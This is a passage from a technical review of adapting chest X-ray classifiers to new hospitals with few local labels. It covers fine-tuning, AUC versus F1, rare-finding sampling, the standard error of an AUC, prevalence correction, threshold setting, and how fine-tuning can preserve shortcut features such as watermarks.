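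Full fine-tuning helped most when labels were scarce. With one percent of the labels, it raised the AUC of the encoder trained on CheXpert labels by 0.058 and that of the image-text encoder by 0.165, but with all the labels it raised each by only 0.011. It worked on samples of fewer than 200 studies, even though a DenseNet-121 has millions of weights, partly because Van Uden and colleagues trained the classifier first. When they skipped that step and fine-tuned the whole model from a random classifier, the results were the same or worse at every label fraction.

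The supervised encoder may have had an advantage because CheXpert's labels include pneumonia, pneumothorax and fractures. To test this, Van Uden and colleagues pretrained again without the label that matched each target finding. With linear probes on 1 and 5 percent of the target labels, these encoders still beat the image-text encoder on the omitted finding, but the image-text encoder did better with more labels. The omission was incomplete, though, because an encoder trained without the pneumonia label still learned from the consolidation label, which often appears in the same images.

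The study has no score for a Stanford model moved unchanged, so we can't calculate how much of any lost performance the local labels recovered. Like Zhang and colleagues, Van Uden and colleagues used validation labels that aren't included in the one percent. They chose the learning rate with validation sets of up to 3,361 studies in Utah and 1,923 in New Zealand.

### Good ranking and poor decisions

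The model that reached an AUC of 0.870 with one percent of the labels had a macro F1 of only 0.315. With all the labels, its AUC rose by less than a tenth, to 0.937, while its F1 more than doubled, to 0.655.

The two measures can differ this much because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 depends on which images the model flags. Suppose a model gives every image with a rib fracture a score of 0.30 and every other image a score below 0.25. Its AUC is 1, but if the threshold for flagging an image is 0.5, it flags nothing and its F1 is zero. A network trained on two or three fractures among 154 studies could easily behave like this, since a low score is right for nearly every study.

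Rare findings also lower F1, even when the threshold is sensible. If 20 of 1,000 images show the finding, a model that catches 16 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other images will raise 98 false alarms. Only 14 percent of the images it flags show the finding, and its F1 is 0.24, although its AUC could be above 0.9.

Both problems seem to have affected the one percent model. The area under its precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a single threshold, was 0.503. If no threshold could have given an F1 above 0.315, that area could have been at most about 0.40, so better thresholds must have existed. Finding them also takes labelled images, which a hospital with 154 studies can hardly spare. With all the labels, the area rose to 0.703, so the extra labels also improved the ranking. That improvement matters more for rare findings than the change in AUC suggests.

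### Pretraining again on the target hospital's archive

A target hospital with few labels may still have a large archive of images and reports. Domain-adaptive pretraining uses this archive for a second round of pretraining. The encoder trains first on the source hospital's data, then on the target hospital's images without their labels, and finally goes through probing and fine-tuning on the small labelled sample.

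Van Uden and colleagues used an image-text form of the second round, which matches each target image to the summary section of its report. The next table shows what this added with one percent of the labels. In every case, fine-tuning followed the probe.

| First pretraining | AUC without / with second round | F1 without / with second round |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.587 / 0.860 | 0.200 / 0.388 |
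| CheXpert labels | 0.870 / 0.866 | 0.315 / 0.396 |
| CheXpert images and reports | 0.837 / 0.874 | 0.278 / 0.416 |

The highest AUC in the table, 0.874, is not significantly better than the 0.870 reached without a second round. F1 improved for all three encoders. The effect on a linear probe was less consistent, and the AUC of the encoder trained on CheXpert labels fell from 0.812 to 0.770.

The ImageNet result is the most relevant to transfer. With the second round, that encoder reached 0.860 without training on any Stanford radiographs, so a hospital with its own archive of images and reports might do almost as well without a source hospital.

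Such a model has learned from more of the target hospital's data than the labeled one percent. The second round uses the whole training archive, about 19,000 studies in Utah and 15,000 in New Zealand, along with a radiologist's written conclusion for each study, which is also a form of supervision. An image-only second round would avoid the reports, but at Stanford, image-only pretraining transferred less well than image-text pretraining at every label fraction. The method is realistic for a hospital that keeps its reports and can afford the computing, but a study that uses it should not claim that the model learned from only one percent of the hospital's information.

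### How many NIH labels REMEDIS needed

*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) includes a comparison with an unadapted model. It tests REMEDIS, a Google method, on six tasks, with images ranging from skin photographs to mammograms. In the chest X-ray task, the source was Stanford and the target was the NIH. The encoder, a large ResNet, was first pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled everyday images, and then trained with SimCLR on unlabelled images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The model was fine-tuned on CheXpert labels for five findings, and finally on NIH labels.

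Azizi and colleagues compared the SimCLR-trained model with two baselines that skipped the SimCLR step, one pretrained on JFT-300M and the other on ImageNet. The AUCs below are averages over the five findings.

| Model | CheXpert | NIH, no NIH labels | NIH, all 27,978 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMEDIS | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| JFT-300M baseline | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet baseline | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.812 |

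Without fine-tuning, REMEDIS had an AUC 0.035 lower on the NIH data than on the Stanford data, and training on all the NIH labels raised it by 0.037. REMEDIS needed about 17 percent of those labels, or 4,700 images, to match the better baseline's AUC of 0.825, which gave it almost three quarters of the gain from the full set. Azizi and colleagues assume a radiologist spends 122 seconds on each image, so labelling that many would take about 160 hours, compared with 948 hours for the full set.

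The 17 percent figure for chest X-rays, about a sixfold reduction, comes from a table in the appendix. Across all tasks, the abstract puts the data needed at 1 to 33 percent, while the introduction puts it at 6 to 33 percent. The journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), repeats the abstract's range, and Google Research's *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision* describes it as a 3- to 100-fold reduction. According to one sentence in the appendix, REMEDIS needed no NIH labels to match the baseline, but this must be a mistake, because its AUC without them was 0.798.

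The paper also claims that 4.2 percent of the NIH labels, or 1,179 images, brought REMEDIS to the lower end of radiologists' performance. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because the radiologists' range starts at 0.843 and REMEDIS reached only 0.835 with all the labels.

Azizi and colleagues list no fraction smaller than 10 percent for fine-tuning at a new site, so they have no one percent result for chest X-rays. But ten percent of their NIH training set is about 2,800 images, which is not much more than one percent of CheXpert. They chose the training settings using all the target labels and a validation set of 17,723 images, which a hospital with only 2,800 labels would not have, but they note that tuning for each fraction might have given better results with small samples.

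### Tuberculosis from a few dozen images

Some of the smallest samples in this literature come from work on tuberculosis. In *MoCo-CXR*, Sowrirajan, Yang and colleagues (2021) pretrained a model on CheXpert images without using the labels, then transferred it to 662 radiographs from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, about half of which showed signs of tuberculosis. Their method resembles SimCLR, but it can use small batches because it compares each image with a stored queue of embeddings from earlier batches. They ran every experiment on a single consumer graphics card.

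The smallest training sample was about 25 Shenzhen images. At that size, a linear probe on a ResNet-18 encoder had an AUC of 0.902 with CheXpert pretraining and 0.852 with ImageNet pretraining only. Full fine-tuning gave 0.911 for both. The extra pretraining on radiographs improved the fixed features, but it didn't raise the AUC when all the weights were fine-tuned.

The Shenzhen images seem easy to separate, since an ImageNet network does so well after 25 radiographs. The disease may have been obvious in many patients, or the two groups of images may differ in some other way. The task is easier than CheXpert, where the fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 had an AUC for pleural effusion of 0.813 with 0.1 percent of the labels (about 220 images), 0.885 with 1 percent and 0.942 with all of them.

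Settings mattered more than the choice of pretraining data. With all the training labels, the AUC on Shenzhen ranged from 0.786 to 0.944 depending on the pretraining learning rate. This difference of 0.158 is much larger than the 0.05 gained from CheXpert at 25 images.

In a larger project at Google, *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data* (Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues, 2022) pretrained a model on 821,544 chest radiographs from India and the United States. It used supervised contrastive learning, which makes embeddings more similar for images with the same label than for images with different labels. A small nonlinear classifier trained on 45 radiographs then detected tuberculosis with an AUC of 0.95 on outside data, and its performance was not inferior to radiologists'. Laboratory tests had confirmed the tuberculosis cases, so the score does not depend on labels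 extracted from reports.

This is strong evidence that a good encoder can need very few local labels for some diseases, but other findings may need more. In the same study, a classifier trained on 528 radiographs predicted severe outcomes of COVID-19 with an AUC of only 0.75, though the future course of an illness is harder to predict from one image than a present disease is to detect. Chen and colleagues also found that, across ten tasks, pretraining on radiographs cut the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 688 compared with pretraining on non-medical images. This figure measures the benefit of that pretraining, not of the local labels.

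### Newer encoders

Google later released its chest X-ray encoder as CXR Foundation. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski compared version 2 with Microsoft's MedImageInsight in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (December 2025). They kept both encoders fixed and trained classifiers made of many small decision trees on their embeddings. For each finding at each hospital, they took 1,000 images with the finding and 1,000 without it, and trained on about 1,600 of the 2,000.

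| Finding | Collection | MedImageInsight | CXR Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | MIMIC-CXR | 0.833 | 0.823 |
| Atelectasis | NIH | 0.863 | 0.822 |
| Edema | MIMIC-CXR | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Edema | NIH | 0.921 | 0.911 |
| Effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| Effusion | NIH | 0.901 | 0.901 |

These AUCs are high for fixed encoders and so few training images. But the samples are more informative than a random one percent because half of the images show the finding. If a finding occurs in 2 percent of a hospital's radiographs, a radiologist would have to read about 50,000 to collect 1,000 positives. Shin and colleagues interpret the similar results at the two hospitals as a sign that the embeddings generalise well. However, they trained a new classifier for each collection and never tested one trained on the Boston images on those from the NIH. They also don't establish whether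 either encoder was pretrained on images from these collections.

In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) tested how closely the pretraining images have to match the target images. The main experiments used a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and compares them. Krones pretrained it on 100,000 images from one of several collections, fine-tuned it on 75,312 NIH radiographs and repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds.

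Starting from ImageNet weights alone, the network had an average AUC of 0.805 across five findings on the NIH test images. Adding image-only pretraining on chest X-rays raised this to 0.820 with MIMIC-CXR images from Boston and 0.822 with the NIH's own images. Pretraining on chest CT scans or retinal scans instead lowered it slightly, to 0.797 and 0.802 respectively. Of the image types tested, only chest X-rays helped, and those from Boston helped almost as much as those from the target hospital.

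The gain from MIMIC-CXR pretraining was only 0.015, much smaller than the difference between ImageNet and CheXpert pretraining in the CheXDragon study at one percent. The number of labels is a likely reason, since Krones had hundreds of times as many, though the two studies also differ in many other ways. The same pretraining helped more on images from hospitals not used in training, which a test at the target hospital alone would not have shown. The AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.749 on a large set of Stanford images and from 0.807 to 0.914 in Hanoi.

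Like the CheXDragon study, Krones found that a model with a good AUC could still make poor decisions. On the radiologist-labelled CheXpert images, even the best networks often failed to get all five findings right for the same patient.

Recent encoders may also gain less from full fine-tuning. Inácio and colleagues found that the radiograph encoder RAD-DINO did almost as well on adults with a linear probe as with full fine-tuning. They used thousands of labelled images, so the result may not hold with a few hundred. Still, it suggests that a hospital starting from a strong encoder could try a probe first, except for findings that the encoder's embedding leaves out.

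### Small lesions

In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five vision transformers, including RAD-DINO, with their weights fixed. These networks produce a vector for every patch of the image, then combine the vectors into one embedding for the whole image. A nodule may cover only one or a few of more than a thousand patches, so its effect on the combined embedding can be very small.

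The comparison covered 3,543 NIH radiographs on which radiologists had drawn boxes around lesions. The typical nodule was about 45 pixels wide on an image of 1,024 pixels. A linear probe on RAD-DINO's embedding had an AUC of 0.854 for images with larger nodules and 0.611 for those with smaller ones. Across the five encoders and three types of lesion (nodules, masses and calcifications), larger lesions were easier to detect in 14 of 15 comparisons.

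Small nodules are harder for any reader to see, so this difference alone does not prove that the embedding lost them. In a second test, Muthyala and colleagues averaged only the patch vectors inside each box and trained a probe to separate lesions from random regions of the same size in other images. With RAD-DINO, this local probe reached an AUC of 0.964 for nodules, while a probe on the whole-image embedding reached 0.836 on the same cases. For calcifications, the whole-image probe's AUC was 0.140 higher on large lesions than on small ones, and the local probe removed that difference.

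The patch vectors therefore seem to retain information that the combined embedding loses. The local probe's task was easier, though. Random regions can fall outside the lungs, so some of its success may come from recognising lung tissue. It also needs a radiologist's box around the lesion, and finding the lesion is much of the task at a real hospital.

Muthyala and colleagues ran a similar test with artificial marks and blurs. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 detected a circle with a one-pixel radius on NIH images at an AUC of 0.978, while a probe on RAD-DINO's embedding scored 0.500, which is chance. The mark was visible in the pixels, and a network could learn to detect it from enough examples.

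The results for local pooling on the artificial blurs are less convincing. For a blurred square 4 pixels wide, the local probe on RAD-DINO had an AUC of 1.000, but a ResNet-50 trained on a small window around the blur reached 0.685. The paper defines local pooling only for the altered images. If the clean images were pooled differently, the probe could have separated the two groups without detecting the blur. The boxed lesions are better evidence because both groups consisted of regions of the same size.

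A linear probe cannot detect a lesion that the embedding does not encode, however many local labels it is trained on. A hospital could fine-tune the whole encoder, which can change how the patches combine, or keep the encoder fixed and train a new classifier on the patch vectors. Muthyala and colleagues describe CheXFound, a 2025 system that takes the second approach and outperforms classifiers built on the usual embeddings. It is unclear whether one percent of the labels is enough for either approach. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 was trained on large sets in which half the images had a mark, whereas a random one percent sample may contain only a few small nodules.

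The usual one percent test on CheXpert would probably not show that an encoder misses small nodules. The test's five findings mostly affect large areas of the image, and such an encoder can still detect them well. For cardiomegaly, one of the five, RAD-DINO's fixed embedding had an AUC of 0.900 on NIH images.

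## What a one percent sample is too small to measure

One percent of a large collection is plenty for common findings. Pleural effusion appears in 95,620 of the CheXpert training studies that Van Uden and colleagues used, so a random one percent would contain about 956 cases. But the sample may include only a handful of positive images for a rare finding, however many negative ones it has.

### Counting the positives

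*A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) reports that 1,431 of the 112,120 images in the NIH collection, or 1.3 percent, are labelled with pneumonia. A random one percent sample has about 1,121 images, of which an average of 14 or 15 are labelled with pneumonia. In about 95 percent of such samples, the number is between 8 and 22. Two groups running the same one percent test could therefore train on very different numbers of pneumonia images.

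Rib fractures in the New Zealand data are scarcer still. The training set has 254 among 15,387 studies, so one percent (154 studies) holds two or three. The chance that a random draw has none is

$$\left(1-\frac{254}{15{,}387}\right)^{154} \approx 0.08$$

and about 20 percent of draws have exactly one. If each of the five random seeds that Van Uden and colleagues used drew a new sample, there was about a one in three chance that at least one of the five models never saw a labelled fracture. The labels would then teach that model to give every image a low score for fracture, and nothing about what a fracture looks like.

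Researchers can keep a small sample from missing a category by taking a fixed number of images from each one, but a hospital can do so only if it already knows which images belong where. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of sampling raises accuracy. For chest X-rays, they tested a ConVIRT encoder pretrained on MIMIC-CXR on three classification tasks and averaged over 20 random draws. With four labelled images per category, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over categories) of 41.9 percent. When they kept the total number of images the same but drew them at each category's natural rate, so that some categories could be missing, it fell to 37.7 percent. Matching images to written descriptions of each category, without any labels, gave 31.8 percent.

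Two of the three chest X-ray tasks started with balanced categories, so the average drop of about four points probably understates the effect on rare findings. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a method whose score barely changed, from 44.4 to 44.0 percent. It builds each category's classifier from the embedding of its written description and adds the embeddings of the labelled images, which count for more as their number grows. A category with no labelled images keeps a classifier based on the description alone. The method requires an image-text encoder, and its performance depends on how well that encoder has learned the words in the descriptions.

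### The standard error of an AUC

A small number of positives also makes a model hard to test. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on one random set of images and not another. For an AUC of θ measured on *n*₁ diseased and *n*₀ healthy images, it is

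$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random diseased images both score above one random healthy image, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random diseased image scores above two random healthy ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, both depend only on the AUC, θ, with *Q*₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q*₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

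Take an AUC of 0.85 measured on the whole one percent NIH sample, with 15 pneumonias and 1,106 other images. Then *Q*₁ is 0.739, *Q*₂ is 0.781 and θ² is 0.7225, which gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.1275 + 14(0.0166) + 1105(0.0586)}{15 \times 1106}} \approx 0.063$$

A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.97, so the sample can hardly distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one.

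Nearly all of this error comes from the third term, which after the division is close to 0.0586/15 and barely depends on the number of healthy images. Even with unlimited healthy images, the standard error would still be 0.062. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, about a tenth as many images, but 51 of them were abnormal and the standard error was 0.032, about half as large.

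Halving the standard error takes about four times as many positives. A standard error of 0.02 at the same AUC needs nearly 150 pneumonia images, or more than 11,000 random NIH images. Some full-size test sets have fewer positives than that. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* describes an NIH split with 24 pneumonia images in the test set and 79 in the validation set. The paper merges the two sets for testing, which would cut the standard error from about 0.05 to 0.024 for a model with an AUC of 0.85.

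The formula accounts only for chance variation in which images are in the test set. Training on a different one percent would also produce a different model, so repeated draws of the training sample matter even when the test set is large.

### Choosing a model or a stopping point

During fine-tuning, a network can memorise its few training images and get worse on new ones. The usual precaution is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and keep the one with the highest AUC on separate validation images. A hospital that set aside a fifth of its one percent sample for validation would have about three pneumonia cases in that set. With so few, an AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of 0.14.

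Comparing checkpoints is somewhat easier than measuring one, because they all score the same images and much of the error cancels. If the AUCs of two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.063 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.028, even with all 15 pneumonias used for validation. A checkpoint that is truly better by 0.01 would still score lower about 36 percent of the time. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest AUC also overstates its performance, by about 0.03 when choosing among ten equally good ones.

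Many benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping a full-size validation set outside the one percent. The New Zealand validation set has 41 rib fractures, about 16 times as many as one percent of the training set. Krones, who fine-tuned on the full NIH training set, used 11,212 validation images, or 10 percent of the whole collection. In a one percent experiment, a validation set of that size would supply most of the labels, and a real hospital that had those labels would want to train on them.

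Using a linear probe, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding the extra labelled images to the training set improved accuracy more than using them to choose the training settings. They use the same settings for every dataset rather than choosing them locally. Training runs for 300 steps, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls gradually. A follow-up, *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), also avoids validation sets and adds 24 unlabelled images per category.

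It is less clear that a fixed recipe would be safe for full fine-tuning, because a whole network is more sensitive to the learning rate and length of training than a linear probe, which has few weights. The comparison also used balanced samples. Still, when a validation set has only three positives, a recipe from a larger published experiment is probably a better guide than the local AUC.

### Correcting for prevalence

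A small sample can measure some things reasonably well, and the most useful is prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image *x* shows the disease are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where π is the prevalence. Suppose that diseased images look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones. The first fraction on the right then stays the same after the move, and only the second changes. If *p* is the source model's probability and *p*′ the corrected one, taking logarithms gives

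$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} - \log\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

with π*ₛ* and π*ₜ* for the source and target prevalence. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, derive the same adjustment as a multiplication of odds.

For example, if the prevalence falls from 10 to 2 percent, the odds of disease fall from 1/9 to 1/49. The correction therefore multiplies each image's odds by 9/49, which lowers a score of 0.50 to about 0.16. Every image's log-odds move by the same amount, −1.69, so the AUC doesn't change.

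The correction requires the original scores to be calibrated probabilities, as Flores and colleagues point out, so a model that was overconfident at the source hospital needs recalibrating first. It also requires that the images within each class have not changed between hospitals. A new scanner can break this assumption, and so can pneumothorax patients who have not yet had a chest tube.

The evidence for the correction comes mostly from tests in which the second requirement held. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* tested recalibration for new disease rates on 30 medical image tasks. Recalibration reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by an average of 25 percent, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and only the proportions of the classes differed. The study also shows a weakness of temperature scaling, a popular method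 that divides the log-odds by a constant. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50 whatever the prevalence. Only one of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

To use the correction, a hospital needs an estimate of its own prevalence. Medical records may provide one, and *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that a program can estimate it reliably from the data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates it from a small labelled pilot sample. The method adds the same number, *b*, to the log-odds of every score, choosing *b* so that the average corrected score equals the share of positives in the pilot. It then keeps *b* fixed and uses separate groups of labelled patients to set the thresholds and to test the result,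 which divides a small sample further.

One percent of the NIH images is enough for a correction this simple. Finding 15 pneumonias in 1,121 images puts the prevalence between about 0.8 and 2.2 percent. If the source prevalence was 10 percent, the correction would change a score of 0.50 to 0.11, with a range of 0.07 to 0.17 from the uncertainty in the prevalence. The New Zealand sample is less helpful, because three fractures in 154 studies are compatible with any rate from 0.7 to 5.6 percent.

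Fine-tuning on a random sample already teaches the model roughly the local prevalence. A sample with equal numbers of diseased and healthy images teaches it a prevalence of 50 percent, so its scores need a large correction. Where 1.3 percent of patients have the disease, a score of 0.90 from such a model should be corrected to about 0.11.

### Setting a threshold

A model's threshold may not transfer to a new hospital even when its ranking of cases does. This happened at Stanford, where Chapagai and colleagues' network missed edema cases. Flores and colleagues describe AUC as measuring an ideally calibrated version of the scores, but a hospital has to use the scores the model gives.

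Rafferty and Rajan kept their source thresholds fixed, reasoning that hospitals can rarely reset them. A hospital with one percent of its images labelled could try to reset its threshold, but the 15 pneumonias in that sample are a weak basis for one. If it wants to catch at least 95 percent of pneumonias, it can't miss any of the 15, since missing one gives a sensitivity of only 93 percent. The threshold must therefore go just below the lowest-scoring pneumonia in the sample, so it depends on a single image. A threshold set this way has about a one in five chance of catching fewer than 90 percent of future pneumonias.

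Tuberculosis programmes have faced this problem because the software they buy scores each chest X-ray but often comes with no recommended threshold. The World Health Organization's toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), sets out how many people a programme should test. A programme needs 138 confirmed cases to measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within five percentage points. At a prevalence of 2 percent, finding that many cases means giving 6,900 people an X-ray and a laboratory test.

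A tuberculosis screening project in Manila chose its software's threshold more cheaply, by matching the radiologists' referral rate. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project ran the software on earlier local X-rays and picked the threshold, 25 out of 100, that would refer about 35 percent of people for testing, the same share as the radiologists had. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5 percent, so the project raised the threshold to 28, and eight months later to 32. This kept the laboratory's workload manageable, but the project can't tell how many cases the software missed, because people with no symptoms and a score below the threshold did not have a sputum test. The share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9 to 4.2 percent around the last change,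 which could mean that the software missed more cases or that a different group of people came to be screened.

A model's threshold still needs a local check after fine-tuning. Neo (2026), in *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, trained a ResNet-18 on children's radiographs from Guangzhou, China, and then retrained its last layer with two passes through 400 images from the RSNA set. For each test, Neo found the threshold with the highest specificity that caught at least 95 percent of pneumonias.

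| Test images | AUC | Specificity at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set, Guangzhou | 0.974 | 0.915 |
| Larger Guangzhou collection, after brief fine-tuning | 0.967 | 0.842 |
| RSNA, after brief fine-tuning | 0.763 | 0.293 |

On the RSNA images, the adapted model flagged 71 percent of patients without pneumonia, up from 9 percent on its original test set. The AUC was still 0.763 because AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas a threshold this sensitive depends on the few pneumonias that are hardest for the model to detect. The second row shows the same effect with a much smaller change in AUC, which fell by less than 0.01 while the share of healthy children flagged rose from about 9 to 16 percent.

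The RSNA result is extreme. The original training images had been shrunk to 28 pixels across, most RSNA patients are adults, and retraining one layer has a limited effect. Neo also chose checkpoints by validation AUC, which gives no special weight to the high-sensitivity end of the curve. However, the thresholds seem to come from the test images. If so, 0.293 is the best specificity the adapted model could have reached at that sensitivity, and a hospital choosing its threshold from a few local cases would probably get a sensitivity above or below the target.

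### Choosing a model without local labels

A hospital with too few local labels to compare models might compare the models on its unlabelled images instead. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) tried this in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*. They compared six image-text models on pneumonia classification, with PadChest as the target dataset and labelled images from MIMIC-CXR, the NIH or CheXpert.

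Each model scores the target images, and the method groups images with similar scores. It takes one group, treats every image in it as healthy, adds diseased images from the source hospital and trains a simple classifier to separate the two. Then it treats the whole group as diseased, adds healthy source images and trains a second classifier. It tests both classifiers on held-out source images with known labels. If the group really is nearly all healthy, the first classifier has a much higher AUC than the second. If the group is a mixture, the two AUCs are nearly equal. A model that sorts patients well produces groups with large gaps between the two AUCs, and the method combines these gaps into one score per model.

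Larrea and colleagues compared the resulting order with the models' true AUCs on PadChest. When each model had a small classifier trained on source labels, the rank correlation was 0.943 for all three sources. With six models, that means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. The much simpler method of ranking the models by their AUC on held-out source images gave correlations of 1.000 with MIMIC-CXR, 0.943 with CheXpert and 0.829 with NIH. The new method did better when source labels were scarce. With 100 held-out NIH images, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the source AUC. Without the trained classifiers, its correlations ranged from 0.714 to 0.943, and the source AUC ranked the models better for two of the three sources.

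The test covered only one disease and one target hospital, and one of the six models was the general-purpose CLIP, which is easy to rank last. Larrea and colleagues also selected target images so that the share with pneumonia matched the source, which a hospital without labels could not do. They say the method doesn't require this step, but all the reported correlations depend on it. The method could help a hospital pick an encoder before it uses its labels. However, it only ranks the models, so the best of the six could still be too inaccurate to use, and the hospital would still need local positive cases to find out.

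## Why fine-tuning can leave an old shortcut in place

Suppose a model learned at the source hospital to associate a watermark with pneumonia. If the target hospital's images have no watermark, fine-tuning on them can improve the model's reading of the lungs while leaving its response to the watermark unchanged. For a linear classifier, this follows from the form of the gradient. Deep networks behave less predictably, but experiments on photographs show the same effect.

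### A feature that never appears gets no update

Describe an image by a list of features *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ᵈ). A logistic classifier gives each feature a weight *wⱼ* and turns the weighted sum, *w*·*x*, into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

If the label *y* is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, the gradient of the logistic loss on this image is

$$\nabla_w \ell = (p-y)\,x$$

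The bracketed term, *p* − *y*, is a single number, the model's error on the image. The gradient is therefore the image's features multiplied by that error, and a training step with learning rate η changes weight *j* by −η(*p* − *y*)*xⱼ*. If feature *j* is zero in every target image, these steps never change weight *j*, however long the training lasts.

The same holds for combinations of features. Every update is a multiple of some training image, so the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of training images. Any direction at right angles to all of them keeps its old weight. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* to explain why a small target sample may fail to remove a bias. A sample of *n* images can cover at most *n* directions. A greyscale radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so the 2,184 images in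 one percent of CheXpert leave at least 47,992 directions that a linear classifier on the pixels could not update.

### Lung signs and a watermark

Suppose a classifier has only two features. The first is +1 if the lungs show signs of disease and −1 if they look healthy, and the second is 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if it doesn't. Training at the source hospital gave them weights of 1 and 5.

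None of the target hospital's images has a watermark, and the lung feature agrees with the label in 82 percent of them. The best lung weight therefore satisfies σ(*w*₁) = 0.82, which gives *w*₁ = 1.5. Fine-tuning raises the lung weight from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the watermark weight at 5. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Image | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
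| Healthy lungs, no watermark | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Healthy lungs, watermark | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Diseased lungs, no watermark | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Diseased lungs, watermark | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The scores for images without a watermark have improved, but a healthy image with a watermark still scores 0.97. Testing on the target hospital's own images would not reveal the problem, because a classifier with a watermark weight of 0 would give each of those images the same score as the fine-tuned classifier, and so have the same AUC.

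### What the target data determine

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove the general result. Let *W* be the space of all weighted sums of the target images and *W*^⊥ the directions at right angles to it. Gradient descent from initial weights *w*_init ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \operatorname{proj}_{W^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

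The first term, *w*\*, lies in *W* and depends only on the target data. The second is the part of the initial weights that lies outside *W*. In the example, *w*\* is (1.5, 0) and the second term is (0, 5).

The proof splits the initial weights into a part inside *W* and a part outside it. The outside part has no effect on the scores of the target images, so it affects neither the loss nor the gradient. Every gradient lies inside *W*, so no step changes the outside part. Inside *W*, the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough.

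The theorem requires that the target images leave some directions uncovered and that the loss have a minimum. The second condition fails if a linear rule can perfectly separate the diseased images from the healthy ones, because larger weights would then always lower the loss. In the example, no linear rule can do this because the lung feature disagrees with the label in 18 percent of the images. The outside part stays fixed even when the loss has no minimum, since that follows from the gradient alone.

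### Absent, still predictive or no longer predictive

What happens to an old shortcut depends on whether it appears in the target sample and whether it still predicts the label there.

If the cue behind a shortcut is absent from the new hospital's images, fine-tuning leaves the shortcut in place. The source hospital's watermark is the obvious case, but the chest tubes in the NIH's pneumothorax images could be another. A model that relies on the tubes would keep doing so after fine-tuning on patients without them, though it could also learn other signs of pneumothorax.

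If the shortcut is present and still predicts the label, fine-tuning sets its weight to suit the local sample. Suppose 60 percent of the target hospital's diseased images have the watermark, compared with 10 percent of its healthy ones, and the watermark is otherwise unrelated to the lung feature. For a classifier with an intercept, the best watermark weight is

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 2.6$$

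Fine-tuning reduces a model's reliance on the watermark if its starting weight is 5, but introduces the shortcut if that weight is 0. Relying on the watermark raises the AUC on test images from the same hospital.

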